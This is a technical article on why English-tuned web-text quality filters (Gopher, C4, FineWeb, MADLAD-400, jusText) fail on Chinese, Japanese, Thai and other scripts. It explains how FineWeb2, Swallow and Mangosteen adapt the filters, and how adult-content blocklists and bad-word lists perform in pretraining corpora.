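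Word counts carry over better than word lengths. Petrini, Casas-i-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths*, used a collection of 1,000 sentences that translators had put into 20 languages. After the removal of punctuation and of words with digits, the segmented versions had these lengths:

| Language | Words in 1,000 sentences | Sentences needed for 50 words |
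|---|---|---|
| English | 18,028 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | 17,845 | 2.8 |
| Thai | 20,860 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | 24,737 | 2.0 |

The Japanese figure is somewhat uncertain because the collection may not define words the same way in every language. Still, a 50-word minimum requires roughly the same amount of content in all four languages. This is consistent with FineWeb2, for which Penedo and colleagues kept Gopher's limits of 50 and 100,000 words for every language but adjusted the limits on word length.

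They also tried keeping all of FineWeb's English limits after segmenting the text. They didn't train models on the result for two of the three groups of rules, Gopher's quality rules and FineWeb's own. They skipped any combination in which a single rule would have removed more than 75% of the data in at least one of their nine test languages, or in which the rules would have removed nothing. Their results table doesn't list the language or the rule responsible. The rules on word length in Chinese and final punctuation in Thai are plausible candidates.

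### Repeated phrases

The rules against repetition fail in the opposite direction, by letting bad pages through. A program can't detect repeated runs of words if it can't tell where each word begins and ends.

An invented Chinese shop page has 500 characters and lists 24 products, one per line. Each line has the product's name, a space and the button text 加入购物车 ("add to cart"). The 24 copies of the button text take up 120 characters, or 24% of the page. If the program splits at spaces, each button is a single word. Any run of two words then includes a product name, so no run occurs twice and the page passes. A segmenter would split the button text into 加入 and 购物车, making it a repeated run of two words that covers 24% of the page. That is over Gopher's 20% limit for such runs, so the page would fail.

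The rules on duplicate lines can be applied without segmenting text into words. If each button were on its own line, 23 of the page's 48 lines would be duplicates, and Gopher's 30% limit would remove the page. The corresponding FineWeb rule measures the share of characters in duplicate lines. FineWeb2 sets its limit at 0.1 for all languages, which suggests that 0.1 was also the correct figure of the two published for the English corpus.

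The English limits on repetition seem to work fairly well in other languages once the text is segmented. Penedo and colleagues trained models in all nine test languages on text filtered with these limits, and ranked them against models trained with other limits or with no repetition filter. The English limits had an average rank of 4.22, compared with 6.22 for no filter and 2.22 for the best set of adjusted limits (lower is better). Only two of the nine languages, Chinese and Thai, are written without spaces, so the average is weak evidence about either of them. Still, there is good reason to expect this result, because Gopher's limits here are shares of the page's characters, and shorter words shorten both the repeated phrase and the page.

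### jusText without stop words

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) used jusText to extract text from Common Crawl for *The Pile*, a large English corpus. They describe the program as "completely unable to handle" languages like Chinese and Japanese that don't put spaces between words, but they didn't measure this. They had planned to benchmark extraction tools but lacked the resources, and chose jusText after looking at its output.

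jusText's own rules explain the problem. Suppose that the Chinese news story above forms one paragraph. It has no links and 74 characters, just over the 70 that the program needs before it looks at stop words. Split at spaces, the paragraph is a single word, which isn't a stop word. Its stop-word density is 0%, far below the 30% that even a near-good paragraph needs, so the program classifies it as bad. The same happens to every longer paragraph, and without a good paragraph to start from, the program returns an empty page.

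A segmenter and a Chinese stop-word list would solve only part of the problem. A paragraph needs more than 200 characters to be rated good on its own. The English translation has 265 and passes, but the Chinese version has 74 and could be rated near-good at most. A page made up of such paragraphs would still lose all its text.

Gao and colleagues found that jusText also does worse on other languages it supports, because its developers tuned many of its constants for English. They therefore kept only English pages. This also let them identify the language from the HTML and run jusText on far fewer pages, which cut the computation by about half.

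Thai should cause much the same trouble as Chinese. A stop word may occasionally have a space on both sides, but stop words seem unlikely to make up nearly a third of the pieces in ordinary prose.

The link-density test still works because it counts characters, so jusText can identify a menu made of links, but it can't identify an article.

### Missing full stops

C4's rule on final punctuation is designed for English marks. The Chinese and Japanese full stop (。) has a different character code from the English one, and so do their usual exclamation and question marks, although these look similar to the English ones. A filter that accepts only the English marks would delete every line of the news story above. Hindi is written with spaces but has the same problem, because its full stop is a vertical bar.

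For Chinese, a developer can add the missing punctuation marks to the list, but C4 would still delete the text. It also removes lines with fewer than three words, and it counts a Chinese line without spaces as one word. Either rule alone is enough to empty the page, so the developer has to fix both.

Thai has no equivalent mark to add, since its sentences don't normally end in punctuation. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues left this rule out but kept the other C4 rules. FineWeb's milder version, with its 12% threshold, is no safer for Thai, because a well-written article could easily have no lines that end in punctuation.

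Rules that count sentences have a related problem. C4 and MADLAD-400 both require at least five sentences on a page. The 600-character Thai article counts as one sentence if the software splits text at full stops and as four if it splits at every space, so the article fails either way. Splitting at full stops also makes the sentence longer than the 500 characters that MADLAD-400 allows.

Gao and colleagues considered the final-punctuation rule too aggressive even for English, but a corpus built without it needs another way to remove menus and buttons.

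### mC4's rule on line length

*mT5* (2020) describes the best-known substitute for the punctuation rule. Its developers wanted to extend C4 to 101 languages, many of which don't use English end marks, so they used line length instead. A page must have at least three lines of 200 or more characters to stay in their corpus, mC4. MADLAD-400 later adopted the same rule.

mC4's new rule doesn't depend on spaces or punctuation, but it is less precise because it keeps or removes whole pages, whereas C4's rule deletes individual lines. The invented English page about a bridge in the previous section passes because it has three paragraphs of 205, 202 and 209 characters, so its menu, two "Read more" buttons and request to enable JavaScript all stay.

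The new rule also treats languages differently. The five Chinese sentences in the table above have 74 characters and the English ones have 261, about 3.5 times as many. At that ratio, 200 Chinese characters hold as much content as 700 English ones. A Chinese page needs three paragraphs of that size to pass, so the rule will remove many short news items that it would have kept if they were written in English. The ratio comes from a single short passage and will vary with style, but Chinese writing is consistently more compact.

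In Thai, the result also depends on where the line breaks fall. The 600-character article passes if it has three lines of exactly 200 characters, and fails with any other layout. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues found that line breaks in Thai web text don't reliably mark where paragraphs end. Whether the filter keeps an article can therefore depend on incidental details of page design or extraction.

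*IT5* (2022), which describes a set of Italian models, attributes mC4's lower quality to looser cleaning, including the loss of the punctuation rule. It cites an audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found that 11% of a random sample of mC4 contained no linguistic content and 16% had the wrong language label. The audit doesn't show how much of this text the punctuation rule would have caught. mC4 also accepted pages with a language-detection confidence as low as 70%, and a wrong label has little to do with punctuation.

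### Other limits counted in characters

Kudugunta and colleagues had reservations about applying MADLAD-400's limits of 20 and 500 characters per sentence to languages like Chinese, and the news story illustrates the problem. Four of its five Chinese sentences have fewer than 20 characters, while the shortest English one has 41. The filter removes the Chinese page because 80% of its sentences fall outside the limits, and the threshold is 20%. A long run of keywords is also less likely to reach the upper limit in Chinese, because 500 Chinese characters are equivalent to about 1,750 English ones.

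FineWeb's rule on lines with fewer than 30 characters has the same flaw. If each of the five sentences were on its own line, as in dialogue or a list of headlines, every Chinese line would count as short but no English line would.

Compact writing also affects rules that limit the share of certain characters, such as MADLAD-400's test for technical characters, which allows up to 20%. The sentence 会议于2024年10月5日在北京举行。 ("The meeting took place in Beijing on 5 October 2024.") fails because 7 of its 19 characters (37%) are digits, while the English translation passes with 5 digits among 52 characters (about 10%). Chinese news stories, timetables and official notices often give dates in this form.

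The same test can also miss bad text. Its list includes the ordinary round brackets but not the wider ones common in Chinese and Japanese, which are encoded as separate characters, so a catalogue that puts every product code in wide brackets gets a lower score than it should.

Kudugunta and colleagues recognised that text lengths differ between languages when they cleaned translated sentence pairs in a separate part of the same project. They removed a pair if the length of one side divided by the length of the other was outside the range 0.66 to 1.5, but exempted Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Korean and several other languages. The news story's ratio of about 3.5 is far outside that range. For ordinary web pages, they kept the limits of 20 and 500 characters despite their reservations.

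### Capitals and bullet points

List Case depends on capital letters. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have none, and neither do Hindi and Arabic, so in these languages the test can only respond to words in another script. On a Chinese page, a row of English brand names might still trigger it, but a row of Chinese brand names can't, even if a segmenter has split the text into words.

MADLAD-400's other tests don't make up for this well. Suppose the 60 Thai menu entries from earlier are on one line, which comes to about 400 characters with the spaces between them. That is within the length limits, and the line has no digits or symbols, so it counts as a good sentence unless it matches one of the filter's unwanted strings.

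Gopher's limit on lines that start with a bullet point depends on which characters the developer counts as bullets. *The German Commons* counts two, the round bullet and the hyphen. *MAP-Neo* has a longer list that includes hollow circles and squares. Japanese pages often start list items with ・ or ■, and a rule that counts only the round bullet and the hyphen would miss a page made entirely of such items. This probably matters less than the other failures, because in *AboutMe* the bullet rule affected only 0.039% of English pages, far fewer than the rules on length and repetition.

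### Scarce and unreliable tools

Some rules fail because nobody has made a good enough tool for the language. Penedo and colleagues found an example in Dagbani, a West African language with about a million speakers, written in the Latin alphabet with spaces between words. Most of their 2 TB of text labelled as Dagbani was in English and German. The stop-word rule should have removed the English and German but took out very little. They had built the stop-word list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contains many untranslated English articles, so the list included English words. With a list from a cleaned version of that Wikipedia, the rule removed more than 99% of the text.

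Lao, Khmer and Burmese can have this problem on top of missing spaces. Making a stop-word list requires clean text, and someone has to segment that text before counting its words. A poor segmenter therefore causes errors both in the list itself and when the list is applied to web pages.

Kudugunta and colleagues found that much of the Burmese text on the web uses Zawgyi, an older encoding in which the same codes can stand for different characters than in standard Unicode. A stop-word list in standard Unicode may therefore match nothing in a good Zawgyi page. They also found stray spaces before certain marks in Burmese, Khmer and many other Asian scripts. A program that splits text at spaces would cut words in half there, and could miss many real word boundaries elsewhere.

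Language detectors can be unreliable too. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues tried three on Thai web text and judged that all of them failed. MADLAD-400's test of document consistency depends on language detection, so an unreliable detector will mark good sentences as questionable, and a page can be dropped from the corpus if more than one sentence in five is affected.

### High removal rates

A rule that deletes nearly every Chinese page is obviously wrong, but less extreme removal rates are hard to interpret. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues segmented their text, used Thai stop words and dropped the final-punctuation rule, but their quality rules still cut 175 million documents to 35.6 million. This 80% loss is close to the 76% that Okazaki and colleagues removed from Japanese text at the same stage.

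An unsuitable set of rules could easily keep the same percentage of pages as a suitable one, but keep different pages. For example, a Thai filter that splits text at spaces might keep a fifth of the crawl, and most of that could be navigation menus.

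## Adapting the rules to each language

Developers can make the counting rules work in Chinese, Japanese or Thai by fixing the encoding first, then segmenting the text into words, then setting the thresholds. The order matters because a segmenter can't find the words in badly encoded text, and a limit on word length means little until the words have been found. Developers can then train small models on the filtered text to see whether the thresholds help.

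FineWeb2 automates most of the work of adapting filtering rules to more than 1,000 languages. Several Chinese, Japanese and Thai corpora use limits set by hand instead.

### Fixing the encoding

Khmer, Burmese, Hindi and many other South and Southeast Asian languages use a sign called the virama, which removes the vowel that a consonant would otherwise carry and often joins it to the next consonant. Stray spaces in web text often come just before this sign, and Kudugunta and colleagues deleted them in 40 languages.

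A single stray space can distort word statistics. The word ខ្មែរ ("Khmer") has five characters. A space before the virama splits it into pieces of one and four characters, which doubles the word count and lowers the mean length to 2.5, below Gopher's minimum of 3. A search for the word will also miss the split form.

Zawgyi, the older Burmese encoding, causes more trouble because it looks fine with the right font. Standard Unicode stores a consonant before its vowel sign even when the sign appears to the left of the consonant, while Zawgyi stores the two in the order they appear. The syllable နေ is therefore consonant plus vowel in Unicode and vowel plus consonant in Zawgyi, so a program comparing the two finds no match. Kudugunta and colleagues used an open-source detector to estimate the probability that each page was in Zawgyi, and converted every page that scored above 50% to Unicode.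 This method can miss some Zawgyi pages and garble pages that were already in Unicode.

A new pipeline has to make these repairs before any counting or matching. Otherwise the segmenter's dictionary, the stop-word list and the blocklist all fail on Zawgyi pages, and deduplication keeps both copies of an article that appears once in each encoding. Kudugunta and colleagues made both repairs late, after scoring documents for questionable sentences, because they found the problems only when they audited the result. FineWeb2 also repairs encodings after filtering, according to *FineWeb 2*, the notes Hugging Face released with the code.

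NFKC, a common general-purpose form of text normalisation, turns the wide brackets and digits of Chinese and Japanese into ordinary ones, which would allow MADLAD-400's test for technical characters to detect them. But it also splits the Thai vowel ำ into two characters, so a listed word like น้ำ ("water") no longer matches unless the developer normalises the list in the same way.

### Borrowing a segmenter

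Penedo and colleagues used PyThaiNLP for Thai, LaoNLP for Lao, KhmerNLTK for Khmer and Pyidaungsu for Burmese. Most of the other languages have no segmenter, so a program borrows one with the help of a family tree:

1. It attaches each available segmenter to its own language.
2. It copies the segmenters up the tree to larger and larger groups. If a group has several for the same script, it takes the one whose language has the most data.
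3. It copies them back down to the languages that have none.

The program copies segmenters between languages in the same main branch of a family, such as from Italian to Neapolitan and Sicilian, but never from one main branch to another, because the branches can be very different. A language that still has no segmenter gets a general tool if it uses the Latin or Cyrillic script, and otherwise the tool of the best-resourced language that shares its script.

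This method is sensible for languages with spaces. An Italian tool will split most Sicilian sentences correctly even though it has no Sicilian vocabulary. In unspaced writing, though, the segmenter needs a vocabulary of the language to find the words. Shan, a language of Myanmar, is related to Thai but uses a form of the Burmese script. These rules would assign it the Burmese segmenter unless someone supplied a Shan one, and a Burmese dictionary would be of little use for finding Shan words.

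Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues searched Thai text for offensive words with the segmenter nlpO3 but applied Gopher's rules with ICU, a faster segmenter. Their 200-word minimum therefore depends on how ICU divides Thai into words, and a developer using a different segmenter should recheck it.

Words and tokens are also easy to confuse when comparing corpora. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues describe the Thai part of FineWeb2 as 51.4 billion words in one place and 51.4 billion tokens in another. Penedo and colleagues count 24.7 billion words in it, so the larger figure is almost certainly a token count.

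### Stop words from Wikipedia

To make stop-word lists, Penedo and colleagues segmented each language's Wikipedia and took every word above a frequency threshold. They chose a threshold over a fixed number of words because German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has only "the". They then removed numbers and symbols. If fewer than eight words remained (the length of Gopher's English list), they lowered the threshold. A page needs two stop words to pass, as in Gopher's version.

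After the trouble with Dagbani, they cleaned the Wikipedias before counting. They removed notes and references, and dropped any article that was mostly in the wrong script or that the language detector labelled as English with more than 70% confidence.

Stop words don't always separate a small language from a larger relative, because the two may share them. Penedo and colleagues therefore made a further list for each language, of words that rarely occur in any other. They calculated a word's affinity for a language like this:

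affinity = occurrences in that language's text ÷ occurrences in the text of all languages

If a word occurs 90 times in the Bavarian text and 10 times in everything else, its affinity for Bavarian is 0.9. Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the language's word list. For languages in which more than a tenth of the pages had no listed word, those pages were removed unless their web address pointed to the right language.

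Native speakers then labelled 2,000 pages in each of three languages. Filtering raised the share of pages in the right language from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran, and from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. The filter worked very well for Bavarian, but most of the remaining Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic pages were still in the wrong language. All three languages put spaces between words. For a language written without spaces, this list would also depend on the segmenter.

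### Five ways to set a threshold

Penedo and colleagues compared five methods of adjusting the limits on mean word length, words without letters, lines without final punctuation, lines per word and repetition.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the minimum for mean word length. English pages average 5 characters per word, with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the minimum of 3 removes 2% of them. Chinese pages average 1.7 characters per word, with a median of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Of the Chinese pages, 2% are below 1.46 and 10% are below 1.58.

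| Method | How it sets the Chinese minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | Keeps the English value | 3 |
| MeanStd | The English minimum is two standard deviations below the English mean, so it takes 1.7 − 2 × 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Quantile | Removes the same share of pages as in English, 2% | 1.46 |
| 10Tail | Removes 10% of pages | 1.58 |
| MedianRatio | Scales the English minimum by the ratio of the medians, 3 × 1.7 ÷ 5 | 1.02 |

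The Chinese news story in the previous section averages 1.6 characters per word, so it passes with every method except English. MedianRatio's lower limit is nearly useless for Chinese because no word is shorter than one character, so a page would fail only if almost all of its words were one character long. MeanStd works better because it accounts for the smaller variation in Chinese word lengths.

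The result also depends on which text the statistics come from. Penedo and colleagues tried both Wikipedia and the crawl itself. Wikipedia is cleaner, so a limit that removes a tenth of it can remove much more of the crawl. But forum posts and dialogue also differ from an encyclopedia, so limits based on Wikipedia may remove them even when they are well written.

### The 207 test models

To choose between the methods, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. They tested three groups of rules separately and skipped the combinations that removed far too much text or none. This left 23 combinations, including one unfiltered baseline per group. They trained a separate model for each combination in each of the nine test languages, for a total of 207 models.

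They ranked the methods in each language by benchmark score and averaged the ranks, so lower is better:

| Group of rules | Best method | Its average rank | Next best | No filter | Text removed by best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's own rules | 10Tail, on Wikipedia | 3.00 | 3.56 | 7.00 | 40.4% |
| Gopher's quality rules | Quantile, on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 3.89 | 6.33 | 46.8% |
| Gopher's repetition rules | MeanStd, on the crawl | 2.22 | 3.33 | 6.22 | 25.6% |

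Every filtering method that FineWeb2 tested by training models ranked better on average than no filter, which is good evidence that filtering helps at this scale. The evidence for any particular method is weaker, because the margins over the next best are mostly small and ranks don't show how far apart the scores were. FineWeb2 also applies the winning method to every language but reports only the averages, so that method could have done badly in Chinese or Thai.

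The experiments also led to some changes for all languages. Hugging Face reports removing FineWeb's rule on short lines, which is unfair to compact writing like Chinese, and its rules on repeated paragraphs, because Trafilatura doesn't preserve paragraphs. FineWeb2 also drops C4's rules because they seemed to make the models worse.

The two published limits on duplicated lines in the English FineWeb conflict, but according to the same notes, the English limit was 0.01 and FineWeb2 raised it to 0.1. The English filter would therefore remove the invented page about the bridge. The paper doesn't print FineWeb2's thresholds and stop words for each language, but they are in configuration files with the code, including the word-length limits for Thai and Japanese.

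### Results in Chinese, Thai and Japanese

FineWeb2 sets a separate confidence threshold for language detection in each language. The threshold is the median confidence score minus one standard deviation, limited to between 0.3 and 0.9. For Thai this gives 0.9, within the range that scored best in training tests (0.9 to 0.961). For Chinese it gives 0.74, well below the best range of 0.895 to 0.937.

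Using a threshold outside the best range for Chinese probably matters little. The models scored 15.1% in that range and 14.4% with no threshold, but scores in both Chinese and Thai vary irregularly with the threshold, so some of the differences must be noise. The Chinese score was 14.8% at 0.678 and 14.4% at 0.806, and the Thai score was 6.8% with no threshold, 6.2% at 0.8 and 6.9% at 0.961.

Penedo and colleagues then trained larger runs of 350 billion tokens after each stage of the pipeline. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100:

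| Stage | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| Deduplication | 20.9 | 11.0 |
| Filtering rules | 22.5 | 11.9 |
| Repeating some pages | 24.3 | 13.1 |

In Chinese, the filtering rules improved the average score in all four types of task: general knowledge, reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and language understanding. The Thai result is less convincing because nearly all of the gain comes from one test, a translated version of HellaSwag, where the score rose from 10.8 to 14.5. Reading comprehension fell slightly, from 17.0 to 16.2, and general knowledge hardly changed.

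The last stage, which repeats some pages in the training text, also relies on the filters. FineWeb2 records how many copies of each page existed before deduplication. Penedo and colleagues grouped pages by this count and measured the share of each group that the filters had removed. Pages from the group with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in the training text, and pages from groups with above-average rates appear once. Rules that are wrong for a language may therefore distort the corpus both by removing the wrong pages and by repeating the wrong ones.

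Japanese is a better test of whether the method carries over to new languages, because Penedo and colleagues didn't use it to design the pipeline. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb2 scored 21.8, compared with 16.1 for the one trained on the unfiltered crawl. Models trained on two other multilingual corpora, CulturaX and HPLT2, scored 18.0 and 13.6. The gain over the unfiltered crawl reflects the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the filtering rules contributed.

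FineWeb2 beat the earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages. It sometimes lost to a corpus made for a single language, and Penedo and colleagues conclude that pipelines designed by language experts can still do better than theirs.

### Chinese and Japanese rules set by hand

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. For Chinese pages, MAP-Neo lowers the minimum mean word length from 3 characters to 1.3, so the Chinese news story passes easily. If every word had one or two characters, a page would fail only if more than 70% of its words had one character. That could happen on a page of broken text or isolated characters, but it is unlikely in ordinary prose.

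Okazaki and colleagues filtered the Japanese corpus they used to train a model called Swallow by counting characters, which avoided segmentation. Japanese mixes three scripts. Much of the vocabulary is written in kanji, which came from Chinese, and katakana, which is common in foreign words and product names. Hiragana is used for particles and verb endings. The rules remove a page if it has fewer than 400 characters, if less than 20% of them are hiragana, if more than 50% are katakana, or if its sentences average fewer than 20 or more than 90 characters.

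The hiragana rule serves the same purpose as a stop-word list. In the sentence 古い橋は月曜日に修理のため閉鎖される。 ("The old bridge will close on Monday for repairs."), about half of the characters are hiragana. The menu 会社概要 採用情報 製品一覧 アクセス ("About us, Careers, Products, Directions") has none. The rule needs no dictionary and is very fast, but it can't be used for Chinese or Thai because they don't have a separate script for grammatical words.

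### Thai rules set by hand

For Mangosteen, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues adapted Dolma's English rules. Apart from raising the minimum to 200 words, using Thai stop words and dropping the rule on final punctuation, they made these changes:

- A page counts as Thai if at least half of its characters are in the Thai range of Unicode. This replaces the language detectors that had failed.
- The filter removes pages with Thai phrases for "read more" or "continue reading", which often mark a truncated article.
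- The filter also deals with the replacement character that appears when a program can't decode some text.

The "read more" rule could discard many complete articles. An article may have such a phrase in a link to another story, and the rule as described removes the whole page.

The paper also describes removing any page in which Thai consonants make up less than 80% of all characters, but this description is probably wrong. Thai has vowel signs and tone marks as well as consonants, so only 9 of the 14 characters (64%) in ฉันชอบดื่มกาแฟ ("I like drinking coffee") are consonants. A program that counted this way would remove nearly all normal Thai. Gopher's corresponding rule requires 80% of words to contain a letter, so the Thai version may require 80% of words to contain a consonant. A developer should check the code before copying the rule.

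There is more evidence for the 200-word minimum. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues also compared minimums of 50 and 171 words using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Mean and median perplexity were both lower with the 171-word minimum, and the researchers then settled on 200. This evidence is only indirect, because language models tend to predict long texts better when they have more context, so a longer minimum might lower perplexity even if the writing were no better. The researchers didn't train separate models with minimums of 50 and 200 words.

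If they are right, the reason has more to do with what is on the Thai web than with how Thai is written, since 50 words of Thai contain about as much content as 50 words of English. FineWeb2's method couldn't have revealed this, because it uses the same 50-word minimum for every language.

### Testing Mangosteen stage by stage

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues trained a model on the text from each stage of their pipeline, and two more on FineWeb2's Thai text before and after running it through the pipeline. Each was a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. They tested the models on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, and on the Thai LLM Benchmark:

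| Training text | Documents (millions) | SEA-HELM | Thai LLM Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 202 | 7.04 | 2.08 |
| + language rule | 175 | 9.21 | 2.07 |
| + quality rules | 35.6 | 17.64 | 2.50 |
| + deduplication | 26.0 | 12.29 | 2.52 |
| + content filters | 25.1 | 17.80 | 2.53 |
| FineWeb2, as published | 35.9 | 11.34 | 2.55 |
| FineWeb2, after the whole pipeline | 17.1 | 15.68 | 2.49 |

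(The content filters include classifiers for adult and gambling pages and a step that masks personal information.)

The quality rules give the clearest improvement, raising scores on both benchmarks. They also account for most of the documents removed from FineWeb2, cutting it from 35.9 million to 19.1 million. Deduplication and the content filters then reduce it to 17.1 million. The final Mangosteen corpus contains only 4.6 million documents from FineWeb2, because many of the others overlap with Mangosteen's own Common Crawl text.

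The later stages show that the SEA-HELM scores are noisy. Deduplication lowers the score by more than 5 points, and the content filters then raise it by 5.5 points, although they remove only about 3.5% of the documents. Removing so few documents is unlikely to have that much effect, so much of both changes is probably chance. Cleaning FineWeb2 again raises the score by 4.3 points, which is less than either of those changes, and the other benchmark shows a slight loss, so the test doesn't establish that the second cleaning improved FineWeb2. The 8.4-point gain from the quality rules is easier to believe, but there is only one model per version of the text, so the variation between identical runs is unknown.

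A bigger problem is that the model is small. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues left out tests of language understanding because the model, with 124 million parameters, did no better than the baseline on them. The remaining tests cover generating text and following instructions, and the scores are very low. In the Thai benchmark, scores on the two translation tasks stay below 0.3, and most of the improvement in the average comes from a single summarisation task. A filter might help or harm a larger model in ways that these tests can't detect.

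The tests also don't measure the effect of having less text. FineWeb2's Thai part shrank from 51.4 to 26.0 billion tokens, but each model trained on only 10 billion, so both versions had enough. A developer who wanted to train on 50 billion Thai tokens would have to go through the smaller version about twice, and might prefer to keep some of the mediocre pages.

Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues also continued training a larger existing model, SEA-LION, which has 8 billion parameters, on the full Mangosteen corpus of 47.4 billion tokens. Its average score on SEA-HELM rose from 39.31 to 43.42, with both versions given the same instruction training. On the Thai leaderboard, its scores improved for generating text but fell for understanding it. The researchers didn't train another copy on less filtered text, so the gain could have come from additional Thai text of any reasonable quality, or from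 the books, government documents and subtitles also in the corpus.

### Automatic limits or native speakers

The table above roughly compares hand-tuned and automatic filtering. The model trained on Mangosteen's filtered crawl scored 17.80 on SEA-HELM, against 11.34 for FineWeb2's automatic pipeline, but their scores on the Thai benchmark were nearly the same, at 2.53 and 2.55. The two corpora also cover different years of the crawl, so the filters may not explain the difference. The comparison is weak evidence for hand-tuning, and is consistent with FineWeb2 sometimes performing worse than corpora built for a single language.

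Automatic adaptation has been tested much more thoroughly, with models about 12 times as large and in nine languages instead of one. It is also easy to extend to new languages, whereas no team could hand-tune a pipeline for 1,000 of them. The 207 models used about 6 trillion training tokens in total, but once the method is fixed, each new language needs only some reference text and a segmenter.

Someone has to read the pages to find problems that no existing rule measures. A reader might notice that a Thai corpus is full of gambling advertisements, that "read more" marks a truncated article, or that half of the Burmese text is in a different encoding. But a rule that seems obvious to a native speaker may still remove a lot of good text. The 200-word minimum is a reasonable guess that still needs a proper test.

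*DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes a corpus of 2,282 languages, uses anomaly detection instead of fixed thresholds, removing pages whose measurements are unusual for their language. It reports better results on the benchmark tasks from the FineWeb2 project. The method saves a lot of tuning, but it should work only where most of the pages are good. The text labelled as Dagbani was mostly English and German, so the filter would have treated the real Dagbani pages as anomalies.

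Some developers may not need perfect limits. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) uses trained models to select pages from FineWeb2. In a pipeline like this, the counting rules only have to remove the obvious junk, and setting them too loosely is safer than setting them too strictly, because a later model can reject a bad page they missed but can't recover a good page they removed.

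For Chinese, Japanese or Thai, it would be sensible to start with FineWeb2's published limits and ask native speakers to read a hundred or so pages on either side of each one. If the pages just below a limit are as good as those just above it, the limit is too strict or the rule is measuring the wrong thing. These checks are more important for Lao, Khmer and Burmese, because their segmenters have been tested less and Penedo and colleagues trained no models in those languages. An afternoon's reading by a native speaker could well be more useful there than a better formula for setting the limits.

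## Removing adult pages with address lists and word lists

A pornographic story can pass every rule in the previous sections because it has full sentences, common words and no menus. Those rules measure only the form of the text, so developers also filter by content. The two methods that need the least computation are looking up the page's address in a list of known adult sites and searching the text for words from a list.

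An address list works in any language, as long as its compilers know the sites. Word lists are harder to use in Chinese or Thai, which are written without spaces, because a listed word can appear by accident inside a harmless word or across the boundary between two.

### Address blocklists

The best-known address list is UT1, which Fabrice Prigent maintains at Toulouse Capitole University in France. Schools use it to control internet access. It has separate lists for themes such as adult content, gambling and blogs. People and automated programs contribute addresses, and Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) used the adult list, which had about 3.7 million entries, to label pages in OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl.

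Each theme has a list of domains and a list of individual addresses. A domain entry blocks a whole site. Blocking individual addresses is useful on platforms where only some of what users post is pornographic. Looking up an address takes almost no time, even in a list of millions.

In the French part of OSCAR, the list matched 32,870 of 52 million documents, or 0.06%. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a similar list of about 4.6 million addresses, of which 4.5 million are adult sites. That list matched 6.04 million of 832 million pages, or 0.73%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second list also covers phishing and dating sites, and OSCAR's earlier rules had already removed pages made up mostly of short lines.

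The crawl may contain more pornography than these low rates suggest. Abadji and colleagues suspect that UT1 misses a lot, because an audit of an earlier version of OSCAR had found a larger share of adult content. A list can't include a new site until somebody finds it, and the owner of a blocked site can move to a new address cheaply. Coverage may also be worse in some languages. UT1 included some Japanese sites, but Okazaki and colleagues had to add others themselves.

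### Sites on the list by mistake

Abadji and colleagues read the first 100 French pages that UT1 had flagged. They judged 77 to be pornographic, though these included some educational pages with explicit language. Of the other 23, two came from LGBT sites, and most were on sites that didn't belong on the list. The researchers think these addresses may have hosted adult sites in the past. An address list therefore becomes less accurate as it ages, because pornographers move to new addresses and other people take over the old ones.

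The list also included the website of the French LGBT magazine *Têtu*. Its 1,063 pages made up 3.2% of all the French pages labelled as adult.

A few wrong entries in a blocklist can account for most of the text it wrongly removes if they cover large sites. RefinedWeb's developers inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and found fewer than 100 wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and news sites about pop culture. These domains accounted for a significant part of the text that the list removed. Since the list had 6.04 million matches in total, at most about 1,500 entries could have matched that many pages, and one person could check them all in a few days. Anyone who uses a public blocklist should probably do the same check separately for each language, because a site with many Thai pages may not be among the largest in the whole crawl.

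### C4's list of bad words

C4's filter uses a list of obscenities called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its compilers wanted to keep these words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where blocking a word by mistake does little harm because the user can still type it. C4's filter, however, removes the whole page when it finds a listed word, and the list includes words as common as "sex".

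Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the English C4 with and without this filter:

| | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 | 198 | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 | 156 | 427 |
| Removed | 30 | 42 | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. Any list that removes a document for a single match would produce some of this difference in length. If listed words turn up at random once in every 10,000 words of harmless prose, a page of 500 words has a 5% chance of containing one, and a page of 5,000 words has a 39% chance. Long reports, court judgments and novels are therefore much more likely to be removed than short posts.

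To see what the list had removed, the researchers took 100,000 of the deleted documents and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The 31% is only a rough measure of the filter's precision, because the other groups may contain some pornography and the filter was also meant to catch hateful language. But it suggests that the list removed far more than pornography.

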